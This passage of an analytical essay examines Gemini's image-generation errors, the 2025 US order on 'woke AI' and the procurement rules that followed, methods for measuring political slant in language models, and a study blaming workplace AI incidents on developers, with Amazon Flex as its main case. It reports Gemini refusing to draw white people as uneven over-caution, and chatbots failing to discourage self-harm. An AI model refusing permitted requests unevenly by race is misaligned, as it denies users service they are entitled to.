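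An exception for historical requests would prevent the worst mistakes, but someone would have to decide how broadly it applies. Black soldiers fought for the Union in the American Civil War, so a tool that stopped adding racial variety to all historical images could wrongly show the Union army as entirely white.

The value, the first of the five links from value to intervention, is unusually well documented here because Google said it wanted to show a range of people in its images. Its reasons are less clear. Google has customers in many countries, which gives it a commercial reason as well as any moral reason. According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant mistake.

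The more serious charge is that Google knowingly gave up accuracy for diversity. To prove it, critics would need evidence such as a test report showing that staff had seen the images of Black Vikings and launched the tool anyway. Without such evidence, poor testing explains the images at least as well, since nobody at Google stood to gain from pictures that were so easy to ridicule. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes and more thorough evaluations, which suggests he thought the old ones had failed.

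Google also admitted the design choice and, in outline, the mechanism. Its account explains the historical pictures better than the refusals. Saying the tool was "too cautious" doesn't explain why it would have been more cautious about white people than about others. A model can learn uneven caution from safety training, though, as the audit of Anthropic's harmlessness data found for other groups.

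### What harm the pictures did

Nobody disputes that Gemini produced inaccurate pictures, and Pichai conceded that some of its responses had "offended our users and shown bias". If the tool refused to draw a white couple but drew a Black one, the person who wanted the white couple got worse service because of race. Almost any audit would count the reverse case as a harm, so this refusal should count as one too.

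How often this happened is unknown. While the tool was running, researchers could have measured it by sending thousands of requests that differed only in the ethnicity they named. Journalists tested Rotterdam's fraud model in a similar way, changing only gender.

Nobody seems to have tested the claim that the pictures misled people about history. Most adults know that Nazi soldiers did not look like the ones in the pictures, though a child illustrating a school project might not.

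The pause stopped the bad pictures, but also the good ones. To show that a repaired version works, Google would have to report both how varied the pictures are when a request leaves ethnicity open and how accurate they are when it doesn't. Reporting only one wouldn't be enough, because a developer can easily improve either result by making the other worse.

### The order of July 2025

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives the full text. Its account of the harm is that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models can distort their output, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive. It offers three examples without naming the products:

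- An AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers.
- Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but complied for people of other races.
- A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The first example evidently refers to Gemini. According to the order, the model made these mistakes because its makers trained it "to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". This claim goes further than Google's admission, and the order cites no evidence for it. The third example differs because it concerns a moral judgement about an imaginary emergency. Most people would find the answer absurd, but it isn't a factual error. None of the examples involves a federal agency or someone who relied on one.

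Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas such as DEI. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

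This last exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. A vendor can meet part of the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so a company with a public rulebook, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, could openly tell its model to take a position. The order also formally leaves the private market alone. But the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) pointed out, and a company may not want to maintain a separate model for it.

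### From the order to the contract

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, turned the order into buying rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every agency to ask a vendor for at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask how the developer trained the model, what its filters block, whether the developer changed anything to satisfy a foreign government, and how the model did on tests for political bias. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

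The rules cover language models. Agencies have to apply them to image generators only "where practicable", even though the order's leading example is an image generator. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends them. Hickok (2026) criticised them on the legal site Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and doing little to scrutinise existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had more trouble writing the principles into a contract. The law firms Baker Botts and Jenner & Block analysed its drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause.

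| Version in 2026 | What the contractor must do | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Bans "ideological dogmas" and names DEI as an example |
| June draft | Ensure that it follows them | Bans "ideological dogma" without naming any |
| October clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective | Drops the ban, but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

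The software industry had objected strongly to the drafts. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that a language model produces probable answers and can't guarantee true ones, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The alliance asked for a duty to make reasonable efforts, and the final clause contains one.

The clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots, agents and document tools that handle government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases a model's bias, and the government may suspend a model at any time. The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates that still use the two original principles. *Pentagon issues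 guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but each branch may adapt the wording to the risk. A vendor may therefore face a stricter standard at the Pentagon than at a civilian agency.

### How researchers measure political slant

The order doesn't explain how to measure ideological bias. Andrew Hall of Stanford University raised this problem in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, and he had already tried one solution with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 language models and asked Americans to compare pairs of answers and judge their slant. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the 10,007 respondents made 180,126 assessments and saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of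 the 30 topics.

Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the models' slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral, a year after Google's pictures did much to start the dispute. The scandal over the image generator was therefore a poor guide to how Google's models answered political questions.

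This method measures how answers look to readers, and a true answer can look slanted if one party disputes the facts. That matters less here because the topics mostly involved trade-offs between values, which no fact can settle.

In June 2026 the Washington Post ran a similar test on newer models but counted the arguments in each answer. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once, according to a summary of the test that AInauten published under the same title. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in the rest, The Decoder reports.

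The most informative results came from companies that presumably didn't want their models to lean left. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot, and the social network Gab says it built its model, Arya, on conservative principles. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but it still gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than one-sided right-leaning ones. Arya made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their output, which would fit the experiment in which small models picked up a political lean from a larger one.

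A slant measured in a model's outputs is therefore weak evidence of what the company values. It may also be weak evidence of a breach, since the order forbids developers from *intentionally* building in partisan judgements.

### Why the tests disagree

On 14 October 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest Claude models had scored 99 per cent on its own test of political even-handedness. These models were newer than the version of Claude that the Post tested a few months earlier, and the two tests measured different things, which may be why the results seem to conflict.

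Tests of even-handedness commonly use mirrored prompts, such as requests for one essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one opposing it. A model passes if it handles both equally well. The Post instead asked open questions with a 30-word limit and looked at which arguments came up. A model could write two equally good essays and still mention only the case for a higher wage when asked whether it should rise. The word limit makes one-sided answers more likely, though Gemini's results show that a model can fit both sides in.

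The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, describes a small test with 36 mirrored pairs of prompts. A grader from outside Anthropic judged two of the new Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. Like Anthropic's own result, this suggests the models are largely even-handed, but it can't confirm the 99% score, because a model that failed on 8% of pairs would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 36.

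Critics can also choose a prompt format that produces the fault they are looking for. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, disputed OpenAI's account of when ChatGPT shows bias and insisted that its own prompts were "entirely neutral" (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). One prompt asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for a government shutdown, and then to explain. The question favours neither party, but it leaves no room for "both", so almost any answer will look partisan to somebody.

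Other studies use quizzes designed for people. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, and found that models told to play a centrist landed near the centre and answered much as they did with no instruction. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a single left-right scale is not enough. It also found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised far-left content more often than far-right content (19.2 per cent against 2 per cent). GSA's clause allows "automated assessments", but if the government uses one language model to grade another, it may be measuring the grader's bias.

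None of these tests shows that the order has changed how models answer. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington changed. The Post tested the models months after the procurement rules came out, but an agency can add its own instructions to the version it buys. Such instructions may work, because Westwood and colleagues found that when they asked a model to be neutral, its answers became more ambivalent and people saw less slant in them. Republicans also became somewhat more interested in using the models.

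The tests also provide little evidence about harm. Conservative critics argue that chatbots repeat left-leaning sources and leave out opposing views, according to Fox News. If so, users may well be affected, since in the experiments on sycophancy, hearing only one side's facts shifted people's attitudes. But the chatbots in those experiments were instructed to agree or disagree with people, and nobody has shown that a model's ordinary lean has the same effect.

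### Is neutrality a good standard?

The case for neutral models is strongest for those the government uses. People of every political outlook pay for its software, and many can't get its services elsewhere. Most would object if a benefits clerk added a political opinion to a letter, and they could reasonably object if a chatbot did the same. Neutrality in this sense concerns how a model answers disputed questions, which is separate from the philosophical thesis that artefacts contain no values.

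There is a case for private companies too. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics and can buy another paper, but someone who asks a chatbot about rent control sees one answer, often can't tell what the answer leaves out, and may take it for a summary of what experts think.

The main objection is that defining neutrality requires choosing between values. The order names one dogma, DEI, and none that the right might hold. Under DEI it groups the suppression of facts, which nearly everyone opposes, with concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars use and politicians dispute. Suppose a health official asks a chatbot why the hospital risk score underrated Black patients' needs. A truthful answer would have to mention unequal spending on Black and white patients, and probably the unequal access to care that may explain it. A strict reader of the order might call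 that ideology. The order's principles of truthfulness and neutrality would then conflict, and an official would have to decide which takes priority.

The political middle also depends on the country. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares how models would vote on motions with how real parties voted. This gives "left" and "right" a definite meaning, but a model in the middle of one parliament could be at the edge of another.

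Commenting on the final GSA clause in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she fears that officials could label whatever they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the company. An earlier dispute gives her worry some support. According to 商傳媒, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and for a time he ordered agencies to stop using them. He did not use the order on woke AI to do this, but he applied the word "woke" in a dispute over military use rather than slanted answers.

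Defenders of neutrality can reply that every standard involves some choice of values, and so does having no standard and leaving the matter to a few companies. They can judge a test by whether people who disagree about politics could all accept it. Mirrored prompts come close to meeting this condition, because the grader only has to decide whether the model treated both requests alike, not whether the minimum wage should rise. Disclosure rules also come close, because a Democrat and a Republican can read the same system prompt and draw their own conclusions.

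This reply works for disputes about values. It works less well where one side has the facts wrong, because somebody must decide that "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines don't cause autism" don't deserve equal treatment. That decision should be based on scientific evidence, not the balance between the parties, and the truth-seeking principle supports this. Many questions remain difficult because they mix facts and values, such as how much a border policy reduces crime and whether the reduction is worth the cost.

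By this standard, GSA's October clause is better than the order. It names no dogma and mainly calls for accuracy and honesty about uncertainty, which officials of either party could enforce. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that it left less opportunity for "political weaponization" than the drafts had. But the clause still doesn't define "unsolicited ideological content". Baker Botts warned that under the March draft the government could use its own undisclosed benchmarks and might treat companies' tests for racial or sexual bias as forbidden ideology. Publishing the test questions and grading rules would let vendors and critics from both parties check whether the government was applying them evenly. Developers could then train their models to pass, so GSA might have to withhold some questions until after it had used them.

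## Workplace incidents and developers' preference for speed

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to trace harm to developers' priorities across many incidents. They concluded that most workplace incidents involve AI with traits workers did not want, and that developers may be responsible for about three quarters of these mismatches because they focus too much on efficiency and speed.

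### From news reports to developers' preferences

The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a news report as evidence, and editors review the submissions. The team used GPT-5, a language model, to sort and label the cases.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect every incident up to November 2025 | 1,256 incidents |
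| Keep those in which a worker or organisation used AI for a job task | 286 incidents |
| Match them to tasks that workers and developers had rated | 214 incidents, 482 task occurrences |
| Keep those in which an unwanted trait contributed to the incident | 179 incidents, 378 task occurrences |
| Keep those in which developers preferred the unwanted trait | 293 task occurrences |

A task occurrence is one job task in one incident. If a lawyer used AI for both research and drafting, the incident counts twice.

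The ratings came from *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about what an AI system should be like when it helps with particular tasks. Participants used a five-point scale for each of 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as fast or explainable, definitive or open to challenge, imaginative or practical, and polite or straightforward. The workers answered about tasks they knew well.

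GPT-5 then read the news reports and answered two questions about each trait. For legal research, for example, it judged whether the AI had been imaginative when the worker needed it to be practical, and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had not been imaginative. The team counted the trait as a cause if GPT-5 answered yes to the first question and no to the second, and if the surveyed workers had preferred a practical system. If the surveyed developers had preferred an imaginative one, the team attributed the mismatch to developers.

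By this method, unwanted traits contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents (84 per cent). In 59 per cent of the mismatched task occurrences, the AI was "basic" (fast and simple, even if less perfect) when workers wanted it to be precise. Legal incidents often involved imaginative AI that made up court cases. In human resources, the AI was typically too fast and too definitive.

The share attributed to developers is uncertain even within the paper, which reports 73.6 per cent but gives counts of 293 out of 378, or 77.5 per cent. Both the reported percentage and the counts appear in the version with the conference's publication details, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

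### Would these developers have built those systems?

The surveyed developers did not build the systems in the incidents, as far as anyone knows. Ranjit and colleagues used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit Americans who used AI at least weekly and worked in non-managerial technical jobs. Their answers show what such people say they would build, sometimes for occupations they may know little about. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues write of traits that developers "deliberately designed", but their rule uses no information about the system's actual developers.

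The rule also makes it easy to blame developers, because a disagreement with workers about a single trait is enough. Incidents with any unwanted traits had nearly four such traits on average. Suppose the surveyed developers disagree with workers about any given trait one time in three. The chance of at least one disagreement is then 70 per cent for three traits and 80 per cent for four. A result between 70 and 80 per cent could therefore arise even if the survey had nothing to do with the systems that failed.

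Some of the disagreements may be due to chance. The team counted a disagreement when the groups' average ratings differed by more than half a point, but two developers rating the same task typically differed by about 1.3 points, and two workers by about one. Each task needed only three raters from each group. With that few raters and that much variation, the averages would differ by more than half a point roughly half the time, even if both groups wanted the same thing on average. Many tasks probably had more raters, which would make false gaps less common.

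The survey also gives mixed support to the claim about speed. Ranjit and colleagues found the largest gap on politeness, which developers favoured and workers did not. On fast versus explainable AI, they found a substantial gap in 16 sectors of the economy. On basic versus precise AI, the pair behind most of the incidents, they found one in only two. (They had used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, so these results may differ from the human ratings used in the incident study.)

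A bigger problem is that "precise" nearly means "free of mistakes". Most incidents involve a mistake, a more precise system would by definition have made fewer, and nearly everyone would prefer such a system. So the most common finding shows little more than that things went wrong. "Imaginative" has a similar problem in legal research. A developer who wants an assistant to have new ideas does not want it to invent court cases. Releasing the product without a citation check is a choice, but the survey did not cover it.

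The study also has no comparison group. If 84 of every 100 workplace AI systems lacked a trait that workers want, and incidents occurred at random, about 84 per cent of incidents would involve such a system even though the missing trait caused none of them. To show that a mismatch raises the risk, researchers would also have to examine systems that had no incidents.

Two researchers checked GPT-5's judgements about traits in a sample and largely agreed with them. But they were reviewing the model's answers about the same news reports, so their agreement shows only that the labels fit the reports. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causation as a controlled experiment could. They also write that developers' choices reflect their employers' priorities, which weakens the case for treating a mismatch as the developers' own preference.

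The descriptive findings are more reliable. News reports of workplace incidents often describe AI that lacked something workers in that occupation say they want, and what it lacked varies with the job. A legal researcher needs real cases, while someone in human resources needs decisions that people can understand and challenge. Some incidents also point to a specific design choice. In one, an automated system kept making decisions about deploying field staff, and the team responsible could not turn it off even when a person could see that it was wrong. An override was an obvious alternative. But neither 74 nor 78 per cent is a sound estimate of how often developers are to blame.

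### Amazon Flex

The study's main example of harmful speed is Amazon Flex, a service in which independent drivers deliver packages in their own cars. According to Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), algorithms tracked whether drivers reached the delivery station on time, finished their routes in the set time and followed customers' instructions. The software rated each driver Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk, and those with poor ratings could lose their work through an automated email.

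Stephen Normandin, an Amazon delivery driver in Phoenix, said his rating suffered because he had to deliver to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates were locked. His rating fell sharply when a parcel locker would not open. He reported the problems, but Amazon ended his contract and rejected his appeal. Amazon told Neddra Lira, a driver in Texas, by email that her standing was "great", then dismissed her by email the next day. She fell behind on her payments, and a lender repossessed her car.

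De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues matched the case to the human resources task of analysing employment data and preparing reports. The human resources workers they surveyed wanted AI for this task to be explainable and open to challenge, but Flex was fast and definitive. The developers in the survey gave speed more weight, so under their rule the researchers attributed the mismatch to developers. As further evidence, they quote an engineer who said Flex's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage".

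In Bloomberg's article, those words describe how people inside Amazon saw the programme, according to a former engineer who helped design it. The engineer said executives had expected it to go badly and discussed only how badly. Former managers said Amazon knew the software would make mistakes, but decided that trusting it was cheaper than paying people to investigate wrongful dismissals, as long as drivers were easy to replace. The study leaves out the article's report that the engineers "worked hard to make it fair" and tried to allow for traffic jams and locked buildings.

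If the former managers are right, the harm arose because executives valued low cost over accuracy. Suppose it costs $50 to investigate a dismissal and $20 to replace a driver. Investigating would lose the company money even if every dismissal were a mistake. If replacing a driver cost $500, investigating would pay whenever more than one dismissal in ten was mistaken. A change in the supply of drivers could therefore change the company's decision even if the engineers' preferences stayed the same.

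The engineers made mistakes too. Early on, they gave drivers too little time to reach the delivery station. Drivers could probably have warned them about this, but the engineers corrected it only after ratings had plunged.

Amazon disputes much of this account. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the complaints were anecdotal and that the company investigated every appeal. According to The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Amazon also said that a manager looks at each case the software flags and that the software does not make the final decision on a dismissal. These statements are compatible with the claim by Bloomberg's sources that people did review cases, but often hastily because they had performance targets of their own.

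It is also unclear whether an explainable system would have saved Normandin's job, because he already knew which deliveries had gone wrong and had told Amazon why. He needed someone with the time and authority to accept his explanation. Hazard analysis might have identified this need, because it covers the people who can overrule the software. The survey asked human resources workers what they wanted from AI, although the people harmed were drivers.

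The study describes a second incident as a Flex case, but the AI Incident Database entry is about cameras made by another company, Netradyne, and used to monitor Amazon's delivery drivers. One driver got a warning to keep a safe distance when another car had cut him off, and Amazon used such data to decide on bonuses. Netradyne's engineers may have been responsible for the false warning, but Amazon decided to let it affect pay.

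### What incident databases miss

The Flex entry also shows that a case may rest on little independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon Flex Drivers Allegedly Fired via Automated Employee Evaluations* lists five news reports, but at least two of them retell Bloomberg's story. A language model that reads all five may find the same claim several times without finding a second independent source. The entry's machine-made classification gives "AI" as the main cause and "intentional" as the outcome, without indicating whose intention it was.

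Companies rarely volunteer such information. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases and found that organisations that provide or use AI had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents studied. The researchers also recorded separately who provided each system and who used it, a distinction that would have helped with the Netradyne cameras.

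Incident databases mainly contain what journalists, courts and regulators bring to light. Invented court citations are easy to find because judges criticise them in public. An employee who waits an hour because a system explains every step too slowly won't make the news. This may be why the study found no incidents in which the AI was explainable but workers needed it to be fast. It also found almost none caused by excessive politeness, and the team acknowledges that such harms may take time to appear or not be newsworthy. Data on harm to children have the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents, warns that reports favour sudden, visible events over slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

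Trends are also hard to interpret. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues report that fast AI has caused a falling share of incidents while imaginative AI has caused more since 2022, and suggest that advances in explainable AI may have helped. But the share can fall without anyone being safer from fast decisions. If fast, unexplained decisions cause 10 incidents every year, their share drops from half to a fifth when 30 cases of invented citations raise the yearly total from 20 to 50.

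To judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, researchers also need to know how much people use it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, self-harm among American users who seek support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's figures and other sources, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues estimated that conversations in which users sought support rose from 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly thus fell from 60 to about 33 per cent, although more people were affected. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT.

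How an incident is coded can also change who is blamed for it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 reported incidents and attributed most of them to the way people used the systems. A lawyer who files invented citations could count as a careless user or as the victim of a badly designed product. Both descriptions may be right, and an analyst who records only one cause will hide the other. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* acknowledges this limitation in its own data, which cover only the most immediate failure.

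### Remedies and better evidence

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues want companies to include mismatches with workers' needs in their risk assessments. They also recommend that developers design systems with workers from the start, and that reformers address the pressures behind developers' choices. These pressures include technical training, assumptions about other people's jobs, companies' ideas of innovation and governments' pursuit of automation. They warn that without such changes, consultation may become "participation washing", in which workers attend workshops but influence nothing.

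Ranjit and colleagues suggest letting workers adjust how an assistant behaves and giving them a say in which tasks their employer automates. These proposals are sensible even if the figure for developers' responsibility is wrong, because a company can act to prevent harm without proving who caused earlier incidents. For a system like Flex, the company would have to consult the drivers, and the managers who decide how much to spend on appeals would have to follow the results.

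Drivers may find it hard to win such changes on their own. In *No Simple Fix*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) found that workers without expertise or bargaining power were less successful in getting harmful workplace AI fixed, and had to turn to the law or regulators. A regulator could ask independent reviewers to examine 500 randomly chosen dismissals, using delivery records, support calls and appeals. The share they found to be mistaken would be much better evidence of harm than 15 interviews. The company could then introduce a fuller review of dismissals in some cities first and compare the results.

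To attribute incidents to developers' priorities more generally, researchers would need records, such as rejected designs and launch decisions, from the people who built and bought each system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that investigators can identify causes much more precisely with internal information, such as whether a company's instructions to human raters biased a model's training. Researchers would also need to study similar systems that caused no incident and to gather the views of everyone affected.

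Companies have little incentive to publish such records. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. If the authorities also required an analysis of causes and gave researchers access to it, the researchers could compare what a system's makers wanted with what happened, instead of asking people who didn't work on the system what they would have built.
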